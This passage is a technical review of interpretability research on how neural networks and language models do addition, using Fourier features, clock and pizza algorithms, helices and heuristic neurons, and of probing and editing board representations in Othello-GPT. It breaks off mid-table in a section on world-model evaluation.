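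The MLP layer can pick out the slice using absolute values. These are easy to build from ReLU, the nonlinear step in these networks, which sets negative values to zero. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, and the network can double that angle because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting score for one frequency is

$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor, which the clock lacks, is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. A clock with *k* = 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. A pizza with *k* = 1 gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is near the centre. With *k* = 2 the score for 6 + 3 is 0.90, so a network can use a second circle to make up for a low score from the first.

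To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues reduced the network's embeddings to a single circle. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The errors on a single circle occurred at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. An ordinary transformer on the same task showed no such dependence.

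Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between these two extremes by mixing normal attention with equal attention. As the share of normal attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched, probably because width helps the MLP layer more than it helps attention.

Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12% of networks with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. The percentages show that getting every sum right is poor evidence that a network has learned a clock, but they don't show how often an ordinary transformer learns one, because the researchers deliberately weakened attention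 in many of the networks.

### From addition to other operations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the clock is an instance of a more general method. They trained networks on groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo. One example is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where doing two reorderings in a row is equivalent to doing a single one from the set. Unlike in addition, the order of the two operations matters.

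Mathematicians can represent each operation in a group by a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of the plane, with one set for each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate *c*, and scores *c* by the sum of the numbers on the final matrix's diagonal. This sum is largest when *c* is correct, because the rotations then cancel out. For rotations the sum is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is twice the clock's formula.

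In a network trained on the 120 reorderings, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One set indicates only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other consists of 4 × 4 matrices. When the team removed the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55. They found the same scheme in seven groups and two network designs, with four training runs each. But in 50 further runs on the reorderings that differed only in their random starting point, the number and choice of matrix sets varied.

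Chughtai and colleagues find good evidence for weak universality, in which networks draw on a common family of solutions. They reject strong universality, in which every network would learn the same features. Similarly, the name circuit in the Pythia models kept the same sequence of steps, but the individual heads carrying them out changed. Anyone looking for the clock in a pretrained language model should likewise expect numbers to be represented as waves, but not expect particular frequencies.

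The evidence for how the neurons multiply the matrices is weaker. In the neurons that handle the 4 × 4 matrices, the product accounted for only 11% of the variance, and most of the rest reflected *a* and *b* separately. The ablations show that the network uses the product, but not how the neurons compute it, so another explanation is possible. Stander and colleagues later trained networks on reorderings under the same conditions and concluded that the neurons detect cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a group divides into. For instance, the numbers modulo 6 divide into the blocks {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

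### A proposal for one shared algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses cosets to bring these results together. The paper starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder picks out a block of numbers, and the two blocks have one member in common. A network could find a sum by intersecting such blocks, but 59 and 113 are prime and don't have them.

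McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets as sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the wave with *k* = 1 is positive for the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the wave with *k* = 2 is positive for 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 belongs to both sets. On this view, clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all intersect approximate cosets.

The team trained networks with one to four layers on many moduli. A single wave described each first-layer neuron well, and replacing the neurons with these waves usually left accuracy unchanged. Later layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula. When the modulus was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn frequencies that matched those cosets.

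They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If *n* is the modulus and a network uses *m* randomly chosen frequencies, then the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For *n* = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9. So four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead of more than 10%, which fits the three to five frequencies that Nanda's team found.

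The proposal unifies clocks and pizzas by leaving out how a network combines its waves, which is where the two differ. It doesn't overturn the results of Zhong and colleagues, whose tests still separate them. The shared algorithm is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will use, but only the more detailed account predicts that a pizza with one circle will fail on numbers that lie opposite each other. The extension to other groups is still a conjecture. McCracken and colleagues ran experiments only on modular addition and rely on Stander's results for reorderings.

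### How the waves form during training

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why a neuron settles on one frequency and why the choice changes from run to run. It studies a network without attention, which had 512 neurons and learned addition modulo 23. At the start, the random weights of each neuron contain a little of all 11 possible frequencies. A frequency grows faster the larger it already is, and the closer the timing (phase) of its wave in the neuron's output weights is to twice the phase in its input weights. The frequency that starts with the best combination of size and phase therefore soon outgrows the others. The paper compares this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets.

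They proved this for small starting weights and for neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. To justify the substitution, they trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions. With squares or absolute values, the network still got every answer right, but with cubes its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is roughly chance. The network apparently relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike.

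A single neuron adds poorly because its output mixes the correct signal with noise that depends on its phase. In a large network, the phases spread out evenly and most of the noise cancels, much as individual errors do in a majority vote. Even in the ideal case, the theory predicts that some noise remains as false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these would fall on 3 and 1.

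The theory also suggests a slightly different picture of grokking, in which the memorised solution is already a noisy version of the circular one rather than an entirely separate mechanism. When He and colleagues trained the network on 75% of the questions, all the frequencies in each neuron grew at different rates while the network memorised the answers. Test loss then fell while the weights were still growing, whereas in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weights shrank throughout circuit formation. The networks differ in design, modulus and amount of training data, so their phases need not match. In both, the useful frequencies were growing before accuracy on unseen questions rose sharply.

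The proof applies to networks that first add the two embeddings. Its formula contains the square of the factor that distinguishes the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. The proof doesn't explain how the attention heads in the original network learned to multiply.

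## Whether language models add the way the toy network does

A language model that completes "27+48=" with 75 is doing ordinary rather than modular addition, and it learned to add from general text rather than from a few thousand sums. It might still add the way the one-layer network does, but it would have to represent numbers with Fourier features, add them by combining angles, and have learned to do so by grokking. Each of these needs separate evidence, because a model could, for example, represent the last digit of a number as a point on a circle and then apply memorised rules to it.

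### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, worded like "Put together 15 and 93". The model got 99.7% of unseen sums right. The team converted each layer's output directly into logits for every possible number to see what that layer contributed. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near 108, the right answer. Others raised the logits of every second, fifth or tenth number, including 108. Combining a layer that raises numbers near 108 with one that raises numbers ending in 8 leaves few other candidates.

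The rough estimate corresponds to waves with a long period (the distance after which a wave repeats), and the last digit to waves with a short one. Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out waves with periods either longer or shorter than about 10. The table shows the accuracy after each filter.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
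| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also matched the proposed roles. Removing long waves from the MLP layers made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit correct. Removing short waves from the attention layers caused errors of less than 6. This is good causal evidence, though it comes from a model that had just been trained intensively on addition.

The waves came from the original training on text. The same architecture, trained from random weights and only on sums, reached 94.4% accuracy and had no Fourier features. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when the team gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model.

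Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, without extra training, after showing the models four worked examples. For the closed models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, their only evidence was the pattern of errors. Every wrong answer from the two GPT models, and 87% of those from PaLM-2, was off by a multiple of 10. Forgetting to carry when adding in columns also gives an answer that is off by 10, so these errors are compatible with Fourier features but weak evidence for them.

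Even a clear wave in the activations can mislead. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. To see why a peak isn't enough, imagine a model that represents each number by a single value:

$$e(n) = \text{last digit} + B \times \text{tens digit}$$

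The wave with period 10 is equally strong whether *B* is 0.01 or 1. If *B* is 0.01, the numbers ending in 8 all get values close to 8, and a probe can pick them out. If *B* is 1, then 8, 17 and 26 all get the value 8, so a probe can't recover the last digit from the value.

This happens in trained networks too. An LSTM, an older kind of network, developed a stronger wave with period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but linear probes could not predict the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings better than chance. With the transformer's embeddings, probes identified the last digit about 87% of the time and told odd from even about 98% of the time. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, while preserving how often each number appeared overall, the peaks in the Fourier spectrum remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

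Fu and colleagues cite both the toy addition study and the GPT-2 XL study as cases where researchers read too much into such peaks. Both studies also removed waves and measured how much performance dropped, so the objection doesn't undermine their main results. But it weakens the evidence from GPT-J and Phi-2, which rests on the peaks. The usable structure still seems to be widespread, since probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

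Unlike the toy network's frequencies, which changed from run to run, these periods recur because numbers are written in base 10. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on sums written in base 15, probes could instead recover remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. How the tokenizer splits numbers also matters. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits. Each group in the answer to a long sum is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carry, so a model trained on long sums has to do modular addition, as the toy network did.

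### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) make the stronger claim that pretrained models add by combining angles. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They proposed that the residual stream at a number *a* contains a circle for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line:

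$$h_a = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\big]^{\top}$$

The matrix *C*, fitted to the model's activations, maps these nine values into the residual stream. A circle and a line together make a helix, like a spiral staircase where the direction repeats every turn while the height keeps rising.

To test whether the model uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with a different first number, patched in the helix's reconstruction of *a*, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. For comparison, they also patched in the full activation, its nine principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and a polynomial with nine terms. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

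| Task | Full activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

Principal components are a demanding comparison because they are chosen to preserve the activations as well as possible. The helix beat them on addition, keeping 86% of the full effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, which suggests that GPT-J also represents numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture. The fit covers numbers up to 99, and GPT-J seems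 to represent three-digit numbers differently.

### How GPT-J builds the sum

All three models have the helix for the input numbers, but Kantamneni and Tegmark traced what individual components do only in GPT-J. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads restored 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. Five others, in later layers, pass the sum to the output, and the remaining four do some of both.

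The MLP layers do most of the computation. Layers 14 to 18 mainly read the helices for *a* and *b* and write a helix for *a* + *b*, and their effect on the answer comes largely through later layers. Layers 19 to 27 mainly read the *a* + *b* helix and raise the logit of the answer. In fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the attention layers contributed most of the information about the last digit, so the roles of the MLP and attention layers may differ between models or depend on fine-tuning.

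About 1% of GPT-J's MLP neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. The inputs to these neurons varied periodically with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Replacing those inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J turn two angles into the angle of their sum. They suggest that the layers use the same trigonometric identities as the clock algorithm. But a pizza-like method could also start with circles for *a* and *b* and end with one for the sum, so their results are stronger evidence that GPT-J adds on circles than that it uses the clock in particular. The helix for the sum fitted less well in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and they think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified algorithm.

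The account does help explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. The final readout is a likelier cause than forgetting to carry. The logits peak every ten numbers, so the numbers 10 above and below the answer also score highly, and a general tilt towards smaller numbers makes the lower one more likely. Forgetting to carry would produce answers 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and the errors did not follow that pattern.

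### Many neurons with narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than one robust algorithm.

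Patching in Llama3-8B pointed to an arithmetic circuit made up of a few attention heads, the first MLP layer and most of the later MLP layers, with a faithfulness of 0.96. In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to keep performance high. When the model completes "226-68=" with 158, one of these neurons responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, a particular remainder or a single exact value. Each of these neurons adds a little to the logit of 158.

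The team matched 91% of these neurons to at least one such rule. But a match required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those the rule predicted, and the team had compiled the list of rules after looking at neurons. The ablations are therefore stronger evidence than the 91% figure. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Removing neurons for rules that apply to a given prompt also hurt performance far more than removing the same number for rules that don't apply.

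The rules don't seem to depend on how a sum is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied the same classification to three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that neurons mostly kept their rules whether the problem appeared as symbols, words or code.

Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total on the prompts the model got wrong.

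### Rules for neurons, waves for groups

Some of the disagreement is about labels. A neuron that responds whenever the result ends in 8 follows a narrow rule, but it is also periodic with period 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be following one peak of a long wave. Nikankin and colleagues say that Fourier features are part of the mechanism but not all of it.

The two accounts differ more clearly about what happens between the question and the answer. If the rules work independently, each neuron can simply add support for some answers. In the helix account, earlier neurons write the sum in a common format and later neurons read it. Changing that intermediate sum should then change the answer predictably, even in a different task.

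Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did an experiment of this kind in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, although not to decide between the two accounts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and turns 14 into February in later layers. It does this even though it represents months on a circle. Because months wrap round after 12, it might have used that circle to solve the problem much as the toy network would.

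The team first searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carried the result. Copying the activations along those directions from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying them from a month question about August into an unrelated sum made it answer 14 or sometimes 114. The waves' periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so the waves have the same values at 14 and 114. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying their activations into addition problems produced different numbers, so the model hadn't yet reduced the sums modulo 12.

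When the model named the wrong month, its intermediate sum was still correct 63% of the time. For example, it could work out that twenty months after October means 30, then fail to convert 30 into June. The model also did badly when asked directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24, the kind of problem the toy network solves perfectly.

The addition itself depends heavily on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting their outputs to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. One of the 28 responds when the model adds an even and an odd number, and another when both are even. These are the kind of narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. But neurons with the same period also combine. Each outputs a vector in the plane of its circle, and the vectors add up to one that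 points to the sum's remainder when divided by that period. In this layer, narrow rules seem to describe single neurons, and addition on circles seems to describe groups of them.

Llama's MLP neurons can also multiply, because each one takes the product of two separate readings of the residual stream. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from the first reading and the other from the second. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this combines the two inputs, and the clock algorithm needs multiplication. But for ordinary sums, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings, so this still doesn't show that Llama uses the clock algorithm.

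The shared intermediate sum is hard to reconcile with wholly independent rules, but it doesn't show that Llama has a perfect algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls this circuit "truly general and reliable" and argues that it justifies trust on unseen examples as long as the circuit controls the answer. That condition matters because the model answered only 82% of the month questions correctly even when the offset was 12 months or less. The experiments also examine only one model and one layer closely. They don't show how later layers turn the sum into a month, and that step could rely more on narrow rules.

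### Grokking during pretraining

Unlike the toy network, language models usually see each training text about once, so they can't show the same long gap between training and test accuracy. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) therefore redefined grokking and applied the new definition to ten checkpoints of the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE.

| | Toy addition network | OLMoE |
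|---|---|---|
| Training data | The same sums, many times over | General text, nearly all seen once |
| Evidence of memorisation | Correct on training sums, poor on others | Loss on a training text is low and stays near its final value |
| Evidence of generalisation | Accuracy on unseen sums | Accuracy on benchmark questions after some fine-tuning |
| Grokking | Accuracy on unseen sums jumps late | Benchmark accuracy rises after loss on similar texts has levelled off |

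Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that, by this definition, a model can "memorise" a text before seeing it, because it can combine what it learned from other texts. They grouped training texts by when their loss levelled off, and benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. They then paired text groups with question groups of similar content. In what they call local grokking, benchmark accuracy rose after the loss on the paired texts had levelled off, at different times for different groups. The delay was longer for texts that the model learned later.

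Part of the effect comes from how the team selected the questions. They concentrated on those the model eventually answered consistently and grouped them by when that happened, so accuracy within a group was bound to rise at about that time. The longer delays for later groups are more informative. The team also found that, after the loss had settled, different texts increasingly passed through similar sequences of experts. This suggests the model kept reorganising its computation, but, unlike the toy study, it doesn't identify a general circuit replacing a memorised one.

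The changes seen in arithmetic during pretraining look gradual. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues found that the narrow rules accumulated steadily and that accuracy already depended on them at the first checkpoint studied. That was also the earliest checkpoint that could do arithmetic well, so the study would have missed any earlier jump. Fu and colleagues found that the waves and the probes' accuracy both grew smoothly while a 300-million-parameter transformer trained on text. Smooth growth inside a model doesn't rule out grokking, because the toy network's circuit also formed gradually before its accuracy jumped. But neither study found a long delay between memorising sums and generalising to new ones.

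Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer only on sums up to 999, repeating about 500,000 sums roughly 1,000 times each. Of the two runs using one widely used training method, one grokked and the other never generalised.

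## Probing for a board inside networks trained on Othello moves, and for world models in language models

When Llama-3.1-8B answers a question about months, it first works out a sum that appears nowhere in the prompt. A network that continues lists of moves in a board game might likewise work out where the pieces are, even if its input never mentions a board. A world model is an internal representation of the situation behind a text. Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models, since a model might instead produce plausible text from a long list of correlations between words. This is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody can write down the full situation behind it, but in a board game a short program can compute the exact position after every move.

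### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, but not the current colour of each disc.

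Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled before play begins. They did not give it the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. On new games, the random-game network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one.

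Memorisation can't explain these results. The team picked one of Black's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random training set. The retrained network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, although it had never seen a game with that opening.

### Recovering the board with probes

Li and colleagues next trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the network's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three options and picks the highest. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of ReLU units between the activations and these sums, so it can detect combinations that no weighted sum can express. The table shows how often the probes were wrong when given the activations after the seventh layer.

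| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Trained on random games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

The untrained network, which serves as the control, still passes on some information about which moves occurred, so a probe can partly tell which squares are occupied. If the nonlinear probe had been powerful enough to work out the rest of the position from the moves, it would have done well on the untrained network too. It did well only after training, which suggests that the trained network had computed most of the position itself. The linear probes hardly improved with training and had error rates of at least 20% at every layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

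### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this board to predict moves, the team changed the activations until the probe decoded a different board, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

Suppose Black opens with C5, where the letter gives the row and the number the column. This flips the white disc on D5 and leaves White with only the disc on E4, so White can legally play C4, C6 or E6. If the disc on D4 were white instead of black, C4 would no longer be legal, but B6, D6 and F6 would be. A network that uses its board should drop C4 and add those three moves when an experimenter edits D4. No legal game leads to this edited position, so the network can't have learned the right moves for it from an example.

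The edit repeatedly adjusts the activation vector *x* in the direction that brings the probe's reading closer to the desired board *B′*:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{loss}(\mathrm{probe}(x),\,B')}{\partial x}$$

Here α sets the size of each step. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers still received information about the original position from elsewhere. In one example, the network changed an edited disc back in the next layer. The most effective edits started at the fourth layer and continued through every later layer.

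The team tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable positions and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. They counted each missing legal move and each wrongly predicted move as an error. Measured against the new positions, the predictions after the edit averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edit. This is much stronger evidence than the accuracy of the probes, because an edit that merely damaged the network would be very unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves for a new board.

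### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes turned out to depend on how the researchers had labelled the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same random-game network and replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose move the network is about to predict, so the two labels swap after every move. Suppose White answers C5 with C4, which flips D4:

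| Square | After Black plays C5 (White to move) | After White plays C4 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |
| D4 | black, yours | white, yours |
| C4 | empty | white, yours |

The discs on E5 and E4 keep their colours but change labels, while the disc on D4 changes colour and keeps its label. The new labels are more convenient for a network that has to predict legal moves, because both players follow the same rule of trapping the opponent's discs between two of their own.

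Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with the new labels. When the labels were black and white, linear probes were only about 75% accurate, and nonlinear probes were 98.7% accurate.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *s* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is, and let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The colour of a disc is then

$$c = s\,m$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose that the activations contain *s* and *m* as separate directions. A linear probe for colour must find numbers *u*, *v* and *d* such that $us + vm + d$ is positive for black and negative for white. Black occurs when *s* and *m* are both 1 or both −1. Adding the two requirements gives $2d > 0$. The two cases for white give $2d < 0$ in the same way, so no such probe exists. A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

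This also explains the 75% accuracy. Over a whole game, slightly less than half of the squares are empty on average. A probe that identified every empty square and chose colours at random for the others would be right about 73% of the time.

The new labels also make steering simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer, without repeated adjustment. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the represented board, with 0.02 errors. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports near-perfect steering with directions from linear probes.

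Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves, which supports the same interpretation. The heads in the first layer also pass information about which squares are already occupied to later parts of the network. A probe can distinguish empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before those heads and 98.9% immediately after them.

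The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, although nobody trained it to. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the predicted moves largely matched a board where that disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

Both studies found a representation of the board and could change the predicted moves by editing it, so Nanda and colleagues don't treat their result as a refutation of the original study. But a failed linear probe may only mean that the researcher probed for the wrong variable. This is a serious problem in ordinary language models, where there are many more ways to describe a situation.

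Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features without choosing labels first. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained them on another eight-layer Othello network. Some features in layers 2 to 4 seemed to mark discs that the opponent could no longer flip, such as those in corners. But the features varied with the random starting point, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may respond to simpler properties, such as corners and edges. Here too, the researchers had to compare a feature with a property they had already thought of before they could name it.

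### A readable board that the network does not use

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of different depths. Even a network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where their accuracy was 91%.

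To test whether the networks used this board, the researchers ran each network on two alternative next moves from the same position. They then edited the activations after one move so that the probe would read the board produced by the other. If the network used that board, its predictions should have shifted toward those it made after the other move. The edit had little effect in the one-layer network, but in a network with four layers and one head per layer, it worked about as well as in the eight-layer network.

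The probe therefore found nearly the same information in networks that used it and in one that apparently did not. One likely reason the one-layer network seemed not to use it is that the edited vector goes almost straight to the output, with no later layers to work out which moves the new board allows. The experiment doesn't rule out that the network used some information about the board within its single layer.

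The same can happen within one network. In the eight-layer version, edits to the last two layers did not change the predicted moves, even though the probes were most accurate there. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and then uses it to choose moves, so later edits have no effect.

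Hazineh and colleagues also suspect that the network relies less on the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues had independent evidence for this. From about move 30, the network often predicted all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board. When few squares are left, nearly all of them may be legal moves, so a simple rule could be enough. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still worked in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. They edited several layers, while Hazineh and colleagues edited one at a time, so the network had less opportunity to undo the change. Most plausibly, the network combines shortcuts with the board late in the game.

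### A board made of local rules

The edits show that the network uses a representation of the board, but not how it computes that representation. In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons in Othello-GPT found evidence that it uses many local rules. For example, one neuron becomes active when a player has just taken A4 and the two squares below it, B4 and C4, are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often right, but not always, because the neuron's activity doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4. Later layers correct the mistakes. The rule applies only to that column, so the network needs other neurons for the same situation elsewhere on the board.

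Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the move's probability by only 1.5% on average, which is consistent with many small contributions adding up. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT has a large collection of independent rules, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites this work as showing that the network's world model is fragmented.

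Neurons that each follow a narrow rule can together do something more general, as with addition in language models. The local rules in Othello-GPT jointly produce a board that is accurate for more than 99% of squares, and later layers depend on it. Editing this board changes the network's predictions more precisely than it would if the network had no board and used separate rules to get from past moves to legal next moves.

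The network's design also makes it difficult to replay the game as a person would, updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, and a game can have up to 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has eight layers. It can't reuse the finished board from an earlier move, because that board is complete only in the later layers, and the early layers at the next position can't use their output. The network therefore has to work out much of the board in parallel. An ordinary program that checks every square for legal moves might also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran them all at once.

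This defence has limits. A method that works the same way everywhere on the board should still work in positions that rarely occurred in training, but a collection of rules may have gaps. With an error rate of 0.01% on random games, the network can have few gaps in that kind of play. Finding them requires tests other than next-move accuracy.

### Same position, different history

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised tests that use only a model's predictions, without probes or edits.

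To show why single predictions aren't enough, the paper describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Only a long sequence of further moves can show that two positions differ.

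For a list of moves *s*, let *L*(*s*) be the set of continuations in which the model gives every move a probability above a threshold, here 1%. If two lists $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same position, a model that tracks the position should satisfy

$$L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

The compression score is the share of cases that pass this test. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after the first list and checked whether the model also accepted them after the second. Two other scores use lists that lead to different positions. Distinction recall is the share of true differences between the positions that the model's predictions reflect, and distinction precision is the share of differences in the model's predictions that are real.

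They applied the tests to both of Li's Othello networks and to transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan. Some routes were shortest paths between two points, and others were random walks.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
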